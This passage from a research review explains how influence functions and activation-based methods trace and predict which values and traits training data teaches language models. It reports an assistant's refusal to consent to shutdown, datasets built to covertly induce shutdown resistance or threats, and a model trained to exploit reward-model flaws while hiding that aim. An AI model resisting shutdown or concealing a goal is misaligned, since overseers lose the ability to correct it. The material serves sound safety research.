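Here $a_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for a test input $x$, and $v$ is the direction that represents the concept, such as sycophancy. This direction can come from contrasting responses with and without the concept, or from a sparse autoencoder.

They then simplify the formula step by step. Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix removes the resistance of the other examples. Ignoring how the test input and the training example depend on shared parameters leaves only the product of $v$ and the loss gradient at that layer. They then replace this gradient with a difference in activations, which gives a score called projection difference:

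$$v^{\top}\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

Here $y$ is the training response and $y'$ is what the model would have written itself. Leaving out $y'$ gives vector filter, the version that needs the least compute. Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations but do not bound the error from the simplifications.

The difference between the two low-compute scores, vector filter and projection difference, matters when the model already shows the trait. Suppose one training response scores 3.0 for the trait and the model's own response to the same prompt scores 2.9. For another prompt, the scores are 2.0 and 0.5. Vector filter ranks the first example higher, although it would teach the model almost nothing new. Projection difference subtracts the model's own score, which gives 0.1 and 1.5, so it ranks the second example higher.

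The next table shows how much compute the methods use. The first four rows come from Kowal and colleagues and leave out the time needed to fit the Hessian. The last three come from Goodfire and leave out the compute needed to build the behaviour vector.

| Method | Data scored | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 1,000 examples | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,000 examples | 1,170 seconds |
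| Projection difference | 1,000 examples | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 1,000 examples | 57 seconds |
| LESS adapted to DPO | 378,000 pairs | $320 |
| LLM judge | 378,000 pairs | $500 |
| Activation differences | 378,000 pairs | $30 |

At the same speeds, scoring Olmo 3's whole SFT set would take about a month with EK-FAC and a day and a half with vector filter. The faster methods are less reliable when the training data are about a very different subject from the behaviour. Kowal and colleagues found that vector filter sometimes completely failed to identify the wrong mathematics answers that made a model "evil".

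### Turning a value into a measurable target

Every influence function requires a differentiable measure $f$ of the behaviour. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of a particular response. This is a poor measure of a value, because a training example can count as influential just by making the response's language, style or subject more likely.

Subtracting the log-probability of the opposite response removes much of this:

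$$f(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{support}} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{oppose}} \mid x)$$

The effect of two invented training examples on the answers about the migrant centre shows the difference:

| Training example | Log-probability of "yes" answer | Log-probability of "no" answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation of town budgets | +0.020 | +0.019 | +0.001 |
| Column in favour of housing refugees | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.010 |

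The explanation of town budgets looks more than three times as influential as the column when the target is the "yes" answer alone, but the column is ten times as influential as the explanation when the target is the difference.

Sindlinger and colleagues use the same kind of contrast for grammar, with sentence pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". These differ in a single word, so little besides the grammar can affect the result. Answers for and against a migrant centre differ in their reasons, tone and length as well as their position, and these other differences can affect the result. A developer can reduce this problem by using many pairs with similar wording and averaging the log-probability per token, as Brazilek and Dunn did in their test of animal welfare.

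The contrast can also miss relevant examples. A training example that teaches the model to refuse political questions might lower the probability of both answers equally, and so have no influence on the difference. If the target instead compared a refusal with an answer that takes a side, the same example could rank first. A developer who wants to know why a model became neutral on abortion after training on WildChat would need the second target.

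Prepared answers may also be unlike anything the model would write. Paulo and colleagues avoid this by sampling ten responses to each test question and having an LLM judge score them. They weight each response's gradient by how far its score $s_k$ lies from the average $\bar{s}$ for that question:

$$\nabla f \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (s_k - \bar{s})\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)$$

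The scores were for misalignment, but the judge's probability of support would also work, and $f$ would then be the support share in the stance distribution. With three responses scoring 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights are +0.4, 0 and −0.4. Features that all three share, such as being in English, largely cancel out. As with GRPO, a question provides no signal if every response gets the same score.

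Using a concept direction as the target is another way to avoid depending on the wording of one response. Kowal and colleagues examined a model's reply to a question about revenge. The reply was violent, but it also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The most influential groups of training data concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking when the target was the response itself, but crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression when the target was an "evil" direction. The second list looks more relevant, but the researchers chose the direction to represent evil, so it was bound to favour data that resembles their idea of evil.

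Influence estimates can also mislead when they rely on a poor measure of the behaviour. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) measures refusal by the log-probability of the words "I can't". It fits a simple linear model that predicts this log-probability from 75 internal features of Llama 3.2 3B, then estimates how each training example would change the linear model. The cut-off that best separated refusals from other responses was a log-probability of about −28, or less than one in a trillion, so the phrase was extremely unlikely even for many requests that Llama refused. On harmful requests, the linear model correctly predicted whether Llama refused 67.3 per cent of the time, compared with 62.6 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. An example's estimated influence on the linear model is therefore only weak evidence about whether it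 taught Llama to refuse.

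## What have influence estimates shown about values, and how far can they be trusted?

Influence estimates can rank training examples well enough that retraining without the top-ranked ones, or on them alone, changes how a model behaves. The main studies trace misaligned advice, flattery, toxic language and refusals, but none traces a position on a topic such as immigration. The estimates work less well as explanations, because the top-ranked examples often lack the property the researchers were looking for, and a trait can have too many sources for a short list to account for it.

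### Texts behind an answer about shutdown

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. A user had told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked for its consent, and it replied that it enjoyed living and learning. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with this reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies, and another was about a coalition crisis in Israel.

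For a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. Another influential text described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. So the larger model's answer seems to draw on stories about survival and parting, not just on text that shares its words.

The assistant had been fine-tuned, but Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only for pre-trained models, so their results can't show what the fine-tuning data contributed. They also searched only part of the pre-training text and did not retrain the large model without the Hal scene to see whether its answer changed.

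### Unequal effects of bad advice

Paulo and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining. To study emergent misalignment, they fine-tuned the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions ten times each. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 9, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, using 12 combinations of random seed and data order for each selection. For comparison, they also selected examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

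| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers (%, approximate) |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| Random | 45 |
| Most influential | 40 |
| Least influential | 55 |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | 45 |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47 |

The differences were larger when the researchers trained on small selections. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher after training on the most influential tenth of the examples than after training on a random tenth, and about 20 points lower after training on the least influential tenth. Training on bad advice about education and cars gave similar results.

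A method can be worse at detecting bad advice and still work at least as well for filtering training data. In a dataset that was half good and half bad advice, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 91.71 per cent for EK-FAC. But filtering by EK-FAC scores changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard scores.

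Paulo and colleagues could not identify what the influential examples have in common. They had an LLM judge rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. The length of an example and the model's loss on it predicted little. The link with overconfidence fits Brazilek and Dunn's experiment on animal welfare, in which expressions of certainty had the largest effect on one of their two models.

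Some examples may be influential simply because they teach the narrow task better. When the researchers trained on only the least influential fifth of the examples, the rate of bad advice in the training field fell from about 95 per cent to just under 80. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a trait spreads to other fields roughly in proportion to how strongly a model learns it in the first, so a model that learns to give bad career advice less strongly should also be less misaligned in other fields.

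The scores also depend on the model. Rankings from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between most pairs of different models, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and it was sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering Olmo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models worked less well than filtering it with Olmo's own scores. A published list of influential examples would therefore be unreliable for a developer with a different model.

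### Labels that reward length and flattery

Influence estimates can show which labels in preference data pull a reward model away from a chosen standard. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In one version, they changed 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another, 4.17 per cent to favour more sycophantic ones. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each version.

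To find the changed labels, they built two small comparison sets: 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was helpful and short, and 171 pairs in which it was helpful and free of flattery. A training pair got a high score if it raised the reward model's loss on the comparison set. These scores ranked a changed label above an unchanged one 80 per cent of the time for length and 71 per cent for sycophancy. Other methods did so about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

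Min and colleagues then applied the length test to the original labels. People who checked the 100 most suspicious pairs judged 47 labels wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. In 100 random pairs, they judged only 13 labels wrong. The method therefore finds real mistakes, but reversing all 100 suspicious labels would also spoil the 38 that were right.

The comparison set determines what counts as bias. When the researchers took it from a different dataset, the success rate for length fell from 80 to 62 per cent. For a disputed question, choosing the set is a value judgement. If a developer built it from answers favouring the migrant centre, the method would flag labels that favour the opposing side, whether or not the annotators had made a mistake.

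Goodfire's researchers tried to reduce OLMo 2 7B's compliance with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. They removed the 30,000 preference pairs that scored highest on activation differences, about 8 per cent of the data, and repeated DPO from the SFT model. This reduced harmful responses by 63 per cent, more than removing the same number of pairs selected by an LLM judge or a gradient-based method. With the smallest number of removals, however, both alternatives reduced harmful responses more than activation differences did.

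Other changes to the data worked better than removing individual pairs. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the highest-scoring pairs reduced harmful responses by 78 per cent but slightly lowered mathematics performance. The dataset contained responses from twenty models, and removing all responses from the four most problematic models reduced harmful responses by 84 per cent without that loss. This may also have removed more pairs, so the 84 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the others. The result still fits the evidence that the source of the responses matters, as well as the content of individual responses.

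### Toxicity, chat data and refusals

Deleting influential examples does not always change a model's behaviour much. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the documents that most encouraged toxic completions. They then retrained the model from scratch without those documents. Removing up to a tenth of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

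They then made several changes. They subtracted each text's influence on harmless completions, so that common words no longer looked toxic. They scored individual tokens instead of whole documents, and marked at most 2 per cent of all tokens. Finally, they kept the marked tokens in the data but trained the model to avoid them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j\notin T}\log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

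Here $T$ is the set of marked tokens in a text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum rewards the model for predicting ordinary tokens. The second has the opposite sign, so the loss falls when the model assigns lower probability to a marked token.

When Coalson and colleagues penalized the tokens that influence estimates had picked out, the toxicity score of a one-billion-parameter model fell from 0.585 to 0.118. This score is the highest toxicity among 25 completions of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Deleting the documents that a toxicity classifier flagged lowered the score only to 0.375, even though the same classifier graded the completions. Influence estimates may have selected better targets, or the penalty may simply be a stronger intervention than deletion, and this comparison cannot separate the two. The penalty also made the model worse at predicting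 ordinary text, though this effect nearly disappeared when the method was applied to models that had already finished pre-training.

Scores from the smallest model worked about as well for larger models as the larger models' own scores, unlike what Paulo and colleagues found for bad advice. A likely reason is that toxic language is visible in the text itself, whereas how bad career advice spreads to other subjects depends on how a particular model generalises.

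Kowal and colleagues applied vector filter, their fastest method, to the OpenAssistant chat data. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the whole collection raised its MT-Bench score from 38 to 67 per cent but also made harmful outputs slightly more common. Training on only the 5 per cent of examples that looked safest gave the same MT-Bench score and a much lower score for "evil" behaviour. The lower "evil" score supports the method, but the MT-Bench result is less surprising, since a random 5 per cent might also teach a model to follow instructions.

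The evidence on refusals is weaker. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. They compared two ways of removing examples that seemed to teach the wrong lesson. One used a numerical threshold. In the other, people reviewed the flagged examples and decided which to remove. An LLM judge then checked how each model responded to 200 requests:

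| Training data | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Threshold removal | 96 | 36 |
| Removal after human review | 96 | 28 |

The threshold made almost no difference. Human review prevented ten needless refusals, but that result comes from one training run per dataset, and Habibi and colleagues did not compare human review with removing random examples. All three fine-tuned models also refused far more harmless requests than the original model.

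One of their findings shows how a refusal in the training data could affect answers about migrants. They identified an internal feature that responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. The training example that did most to link this feature with refusal paired a request for reasons someone cannot speak English with a response that declined to answer. A developer might include such an example for safety and end up with a model that avoids ordinary questions about language and integration.

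### Whether influential examples have the property in question

Grammar and simple facts allow a stricter test than values do, because researchers can identify most of the relevant training text. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a set of up to 5.6 billion tokens and another on the same set without the sentences with a certain property, such as reflexive pronouns. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences were a known cause of the right answers. Then they checked how many of these sentences appeared among the ten ranked most influential for each question.

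The influence estimates' best results ranged from 86 per cent for phrases such as "there are few" to 30 per cent for reflexive pronouns. For facts, the best results were 35 per cent with one training set and 26 per cent with another. The estimates did far worse on reflexive pronouns than a much simpler method, a search for shared keywords, which found sentences containing them every time.

Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, though, two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments' high ranking to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight.

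Values are probably harder to trace. No filter can find every sentence that bears on whether a town should accept migrants, so researchers can't build an equally clear answer key. The grammar results suggest that the top examples for this question would include many that merely mention towns or migrants and some that support a position indirectly. Sindlinger and colleagues also used small models in this test and trained each one only once.

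### What the estimates are estimating

A ranking can also mispredict the effect of removing examples, because the estimates describe how a finished model responds to a small change, not what retraining would produce. Grosse and colleagues confirmed that EK-FAC approximates this response well, but left open how well the response reflects what happens in training. They expect it to miss large reorganisations inside the network.

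This could matter for values a model learns early, such as the neutrality models picked up from WildChat in *Value Drifts*. By the end of training, the model already declines to take sides, so training on another refusal changes it little. An estimate based only on the finished model may therefore understate how much the early refusals contributed.

Kowal and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that an influence score can be large even when the meaning of a model's answers barely changes. A score can reflect a shift in probabilities that doesn't change which position the model takes.

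Retraining without whole groups of examples can reveal effects that the estimates miss because examples are redundant. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked its method this way, training 270 models, each without a particular group of sentences. This was feasible because the models had only 67 million parameters.

### Why opposing examples lose

Finding the training example with the most influence on a behaviour does not explain why the model learned that behaviour and not its opposite, because any ranking by influence has both a top and a bottom. In Goodfire's data, the five highest-scoring pairs had similarities of 0.57 to 0.59 with the harmful behaviour, and their preferred responses complied with dubious requests. The five lowest-scoring pairs had similarities of −0.57 to −0.63, and their preferred responses refused requests, including one for a sarcastic critique of a children's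 television programme. The model became more compliant even though the two extremes were about equally strong.

The examples at the extremes may not decide the outcome at all. Suppose that a dataset affects support for the migrant centre in the following way, and that the effects simply add up:

| Examples | Number | Effect of each | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns in favour of migration | 10 | +0.05 | +0.5 |
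| Columns against migration | 10 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| Answers on other subjects with a slightly welcoming tone | 5,000 | +0.001 | +5.0 |

The ten columns in favour would top the list, but the ten columns against cancel them out. The model supports the centre because of the 5,000 answers on other subjects, which someone reading only the top of the list would not see.

Adding up influence by group addresses part of this problem. The groups can be topics, data sources or the models that wrote the responses. Kowal and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to group examples with similar content, and Goodfire's results show that grouping by the model that wrote the responses can work. In the invented dataset, a total for each group would reveal the welcoming answers. But errors in thousands of small estimates can also add up, so a large total still needs to be checked by retraining.

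Group totals show which parts of the data had the most influence, but they do not explain why a model goes from a welcoming tone to supporting a migrant centre. Paulo and colleagues confirmed by retraining that their rankings were reliable, but still could not explain them.

### When any large part of the data is enough

Most data attribution methods estimate what would happen without a few training examples. Google DeepMind raises a problem with this approach. If any large enough part of the data would produce a trait, removing a few examples has no effect, and a low score for each of them is correct but uninformative. Similarly, in an election won by 1,000 votes, no single vote changed the result, though together the votes decided it.

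The bad career advice is close to this case. A random 5 per cent of it, about 295 examples, made Olmo as misaligned as the full set did. Removing the most influential fifth left 4,720 examples, 16 times as many as in that random sample, so it is unsurprising that misalignment fell by only five points.

Training on a selection of examples gives a clearer answer than removing those examples from the data. When Paulo and colleagues trained on separate tenths of the data, results for the most and least influential tenths differed by about 40 points, whereas removing examples had suggested modest differences. However, the model may overfit to a small selection.

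Swapping responses avoids that drawback because the prompts and the amount of data stay the same. Google DeepMind also recommends it because a developer can swap as much of the data as necessary, and because replacing a response changes the model more than removing it, which makes the effect easier to detect. In Gemini, for example, a swap largely removed date confusion, but a deletion did not.

But swapping labels tests something different from removing examples. Reversing the labels on Goodfire's pairs took away examples that rewarded compliance and added examples that rewarded refusal, so the larger reduction, 78 per cent instead of 63, combines both effects. A successful swap therefore shows that a set of prompts can control a behaviour, but not that the original responses to those prompts were its only cause.

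### What a score can support as evidence

A high influence score is a good reason to read an example. Suppose a developer wants to know why a model supports the migrant centre, and scores every example in the SFT data. The 500 highest-scoring examples are the ones most likely to push this model, in roughly its present state, towards the developer's chosen target answers. The ranking alone doesn't support a stronger claim, and it may not hold for another model or other target answers.

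Retraining can show whether the highly ranked examples affect the model's stance. The developer would train several models without the 500 influential examples and several without 500 random ones, then compare how often they support the centre. If the share of support is 0.60 with all the data, 0.59 without the random examples and 0.52 without the influential ones, and repeated runs differ by only about 0.01, the influential examples contributed to the support. They don't explain all of it, because the model still supports the centre more often than not without them.

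If removing examples doesn't change the model's values, a developer can't conclude that the data are neutral, because the remaining examples may teach the same position. The next test would be to swap the responses or leave out an entire source.

An example can also score high without being wrong. An accurate report on labour shortages might rank first because it makes support for the centre more likely. The developer would still have to decide whether the model should learn from it.

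## Can anyone tell from a dataset what values it will teach?

Influence estimates require a trained model and a behaviour that someone has already noticed, but a developer would rather know what a dataset will do before training on it. People can recognise a position stated openly in the data, but in the main test so far they did only slightly better than guessing when the effect lay outside the data's subject matter. Calculations on a model's internal activity can detect some of these effects. They work best for broad tendencies such as compliance, and they predict the size of a change poorly.

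### Datasets that look harmless

Ye and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, published 6,575 small datasets with side effects. They targeted eight behaviours. Four concern safety: giving instructions for self-harm, encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user and resisting shutdown. The other four are speaking as a person from the nineteenth century, losing composure under criticism, preferring academia, and siding with an invading alien civilisation.

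One dataset includes help with a CV, an itinerary for Tokyo and a story about a golden retriever that finds a tennis ball. After training on this dataset, a model called resistance to a morally superior alien civilisation "a moral failure".

The researchers define such datasets by three criteria. The first is elicitation, which means that training makes the behaviour more frequent. They fine-tune a model on the dataset, ask it 75 to 96 test questions and have an LLM judge score the answers:

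$$E_B(M_D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_B,\;y\sim M_D(x)}\big[J_B(x,y)\big]$$

Here $M_D$ is the model after training on dataset $D$, $P_B$ is the set of test questions for behaviour $B$, and $J_B$ is the judge's score of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. For the nineteenth-century persona, an answer that gives the date as 12 June 1874 scores 1, one written as if by someone living in 1923 scores 0.5, one that mentions a brass lamp in passing scores 0.2, and one that gives the year as 2023 scores 0. Those four answers average 0.425. A dataset passes if the model's average after fine-tuning is clearly higher than before.

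Naturalness measures how much a dataset resembles ordinary fine-tuning data. An LLM judge repeatedly picks the more natural of two datasets, and a Bradley–Terry model turns its choices into ratings. Many of the datasets rate as highly as real supervised fine-tuning data from Tülu 3, while the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment rates far lower.

Surprisingness measures how badly LLM auditors predict a dataset's effect from its contents. In one version, three models each chose from the eight behaviours, and all three failed to pick the target behaviour for 20 per cent of the datasets. In the other, a single model listed four guesses of its own, and none matched for 19 per cent of the datasets.

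Only elicitation has a cut-off, so the collection also contains datasets that look odd or whose effects are easy to guess.

### What people and models could predict

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of the datasets. Each person read nine datasets and chose one of the eight behaviours for each. One of the nine was an attention check that displayed its behaviour openly. Four people failed it, and the other 21 made 168 predictions. They saw ten examples at first and could open all 150, which they did in 35 per cent of cases. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset.

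After the study, the team found that many datasets cause several of the eight behaviours, so it counted any of those as a correct answer. The table shows both ways of scoring.

| Correct answer | Guessing (%) | Researchers (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 50 | 63 | 86 |
| Only the target behaviour | 12.5 | 21 | 57 |

The figure of 86 per cent overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, could tell what a dataset would teach. When it missed the target, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 per cent of the datasets in the study cause. Anyone who gave that answer every time would have been right slightly more often than the researchers. But the model did much better than people under the stricter scoring, so it must have detected something in the data that they missed. Larger models were not reliably better at this than smaller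 ones.

The researchers' accuracy was 24 percentage points above chance on the datasets that the LLM auditors found easiest and 5 points above chance on the hardest. (One sentence in the paper appears to reverse these two groups, but the figure caption supports this order.) The researchers had a short list of possible effects and knew that each dataset had at least one, whereas a developer has no list and doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

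The study can't show how often ordinary data would mislead a reader, because Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for hard cases. They also ran the search on a small model, Qwen3 1.7B. When they trained five other models with up to 14 billion parameters, 72 per cent of the datasets had the same effect on all five. The share was 84 per cent for datasets whose effects the auditors had predicted, but 53 per cent for datasets whose effects no auditor had predicted, so some of the most surprising effects may be quirks of particular models. Many effects were modest, and some disappeared when the team trained the same model again. All the data are synthetic, and a dataset of 150 examples is tiny compared with a commercial one.

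### Searching the data with a suspicion in mind

Reading a dataset works better when the data describes the behaviour and the reader has some idea what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide that aim. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. All three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

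The training data contained documents describing the supposed flaws, so a team that noticed an odd habit could search the data for an explanation. We can't tell from the game how much the data helped by itself, because the three successful teams also had the model's weights. The data was also easier to interpret than the Transluce datasets, most of which never mention the behaviour they cause.

Keyword searches fail when the text contains no visible sign of the effect. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used four datasets designed to make a model prefer pandas, New York, the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. People and language models had removed any visible reference to these targets. A keyword search predicted no effect from any of the datasets, and neither did GPT-4o after reading the text.

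### Persona vectors as a screen

A model's activations can reveal patterns in training data that a reader would not see in the text. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. To screen data, they compare each training response with the model's own along these directions, and call the resulting score the projection difference. Its average over a dataset indicates how strongly training will push the model towards the trait. Researchers can rank datasets by this average, but to predict a trait score from it, they must first train the same model on several other datasets to see how the two are related.

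Kowal and colleagues tested this score and others by retraining two models on parts of four datasets that were each half harmless and half bad. Training on only the 10 to 20 per cent of examples a method ranked highest could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the full dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, and the selected examples gave roughly ten times that. Like vector filter, the projection difference was less reliable when the training data and the test questions covered different subjects.

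The same approach can find risks in ordinary instruction data. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied why training on harmless examples makes models less safe. After such training, Llama 3 8B's activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model complied with the harmful ones more readily. So they computed a direction from responses that comply with harmful requests and responses that refuse them, and scored each training example by how far it would shift the model along that direction. In Alpaca and Dolly, another instruction dataset, the scores separated examples that weakened safety more from those that weakened it less.

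Toxicity filters miss these examples because nothing in them is toxic. Zhang and colleagues found that the riskiest ones tended to be open-ended questions with long answers. Developers who keep the longest answers because they seem thorough may therefore also make their models more compliant.

Wang and colleagues predict a dataset's effect by simulating it. They average the model's activations at the last token of each training example, then add this average $\bar h$ to the activations $a$ while the untrained model answers a test question:

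$$\tilde a = a + \alpha\,\bar h$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the alteration. If the altered model names pandas as its favourite animal more often, the researchers expect training on the data to have the same effect. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B named each target before training, in the simulation, and after training.

| Target | Before training (%) | Predicted (%) | After training (%) |
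|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions are close for pandas and the United Kingdom. For Reagan, the method predicts the right direction but misses most of the change, and for New York it predicts the wrong direction. The researchers also tried several values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 8 and reported the best result, but a developer could not tell which value is best before training the model. The simulation took about 450 seconds, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for training, but developers have to choose which questions to test, and one who never asked about political leaders would not discover the preference for Reagan.

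### The calculation for Olmo's values

Sun and colleagues predicted changes in Olmo 3's whole value ranking from the DPO data. For each of 265 values, they derived a direction $v_k$ from the activations on example responses that express the value to different degrees. For each preference pair, they subtracted the average activations on the rejected response from those on the preferred one. The predicted push towards value $k$ is

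$$s_k = v_k \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i,y_{w,i})-a(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $a$ stands for the average activations.

An invented model with only two activations shows how this works. In the first pair, the preferred response has activations (1, 3) and the rejected one (3, 2), so the difference is (−2, 1). In the second pair, they are (2, 2) and (2, 1), and the difference is (0, 1). The average difference is (−1, 1). Multiplying it by each value's direction gives the scores:

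| Value | Direction | Score | Actual change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal orientation | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | +0.3 |
| Empathy | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Child safety | (1, 0) | −1.0 | −0.4 |

The scores put the three values in the same order as the actual changes, so the rank correlation is 1. If empathy had fallen more than child safety, the last two would have swapped places and the correlation would have been 0.5. Empathy has a positive score even though it declined. The directions may share a component that almost any dataset would push along, so the researchers compare scores across values rather than interpret a single score as a rise or a fall.

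For Olmo's DPO stage, the changes predicted without any training had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. A correlation of 0 would mean the predicted order was unrelated to the actual order, and 1 would mean the two orders were identical.

### How much of the prediction is about safety

This result is less impressive than 265 separate correct predictions would be. Most of the change during DPO came from Olmo refusing less often, and Sun and colleagues think their method probably detected mainly that. The value directions also overlap heavily, and much of their variation lies along two shared directions, one from safe to unsafe and the other from emotion to logic. If the first activation in the example above represented caution, a single fall in caution would lower child safety and raise goal orientation, even if the data taught nothing separate about either.

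The calculation is still useful because it predicts whether refusals will become more or less common, which we can't tell just from knowing which values go with refusal. For some of the other models the team tested, the predictions also explained more than a change in refusals alone would.

Using 1 per cent of the data gave similar and stable predictions. This would be expected if the lesson is spread thinly over many examples, because the average over a few thousand pairs is then close to the average over all of them. Sampling reduces the computation needed for screening, but a small sample is poor at detecting rare lessons. If 200 pairs in a set of 200,000 taught a position on immigration, a 1 per cent sample would contain about two of them, and they would hardly affect its average.

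The method also predicted poorly for Olmo's SFT stages, where it compares the dataset's responses with the model's own. A base model's own response may be a poor point of comparison because SFT changes the model so much. This is a serious gap because most experiments found the largest value changes during SFT. The method also failed for the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF because it compares the preferred response only with the rejected one, not with what Olmo would have written.

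The researchers compared activations with text embeddings, which a separate model produces from the text alone. Embeddings gave better predictions for SFT, and activations did for DPO. For a dataset of buggy code, embeddings could not predict the change in values, presumably because the text looked like ordinary programming, while predictions from activations correlated moderately with the change.

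### When half a dataset teaches more than the whole

The researchers also trained models on selected halves of datasets. SFT on only the safer half of WildChat made Olmo safer than SFT on all of it did. DPO on the less safe half of HH-RLHF's helpfulness data made Olmo less safe than DPO on all of that data did.

To see why, suppose the examples in one half of a dataset push the model towards safety by 3 units on average, and those in the other half push it away by 1. The average for the whole set is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so removing the opposing half triples the average push. A filter that removes a minority of dissenting examples can therefore strengthen the majority's position without adding any new argument for it. If a developer deletes low-scoring answers and most of them happen to oppose the migrant centre, the model may support the centre more strongly than if it had been trained on all the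 answers.

The average explains only part of the change. Training on only the half that opposed the overall trend produced smaller, less predictable changes. The researchers suggest that the strength, coherence and quality of the examples also matter, but their method doesn't measure these. It ranks the values by expected change but doesn't predict the size of the changes, so it could not predict that models trained on bad medical or financial advice would become openly misaligned.

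### Finding changes that nobody thought to test

Persona vectors and value directions require a developer to name the trait first. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, instead search preference data for anything that separates preferred from rejected responses. They use a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, and group features that tend to occur together. They also group preference pairs with similar content. For each group of pairs $B_k$ and group of features $m$, they calculate

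$$\text{contrast}_{k,m}=\bar u_m(\text{pairs in }B_k)-\bar u_m(\text{all other pairs})$$

Here $\bar u_m$ is the average score across a group of pairs. A pair's score is positive if the features appear more in its preferred response and negative if they appear more in its rejected one. If refusal features average −0.30 in pairs about dangerous requests and +0.05 in other pairs, the difference is −0.35, and the model should learn to refuse dangerous requests less. Subtracting the average for other pairs removes patterns common to the whole dataset, such as preferred responses being longer.

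Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire applied this method to the preference data for Olmo 3 and then trained Llama 3.1 8B on that data. The predictions explained 90 per cent of the variation in how the model's features changed. A second version of the method, which starts from groups of similar prompts, explained 58 per cent. Many of those groups make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, so their effects on the model are harder to detect.

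The analysis found that the data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. It also became more willing to accept users' speculative physics and added more links to answers on sensitive subjects. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops Olmo, reports that preference training made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change few developers would have thought to test for. Goodfire could trace such changes to individual examples because Ai2 publishes the preference pairs, intermediate models and training recipes.

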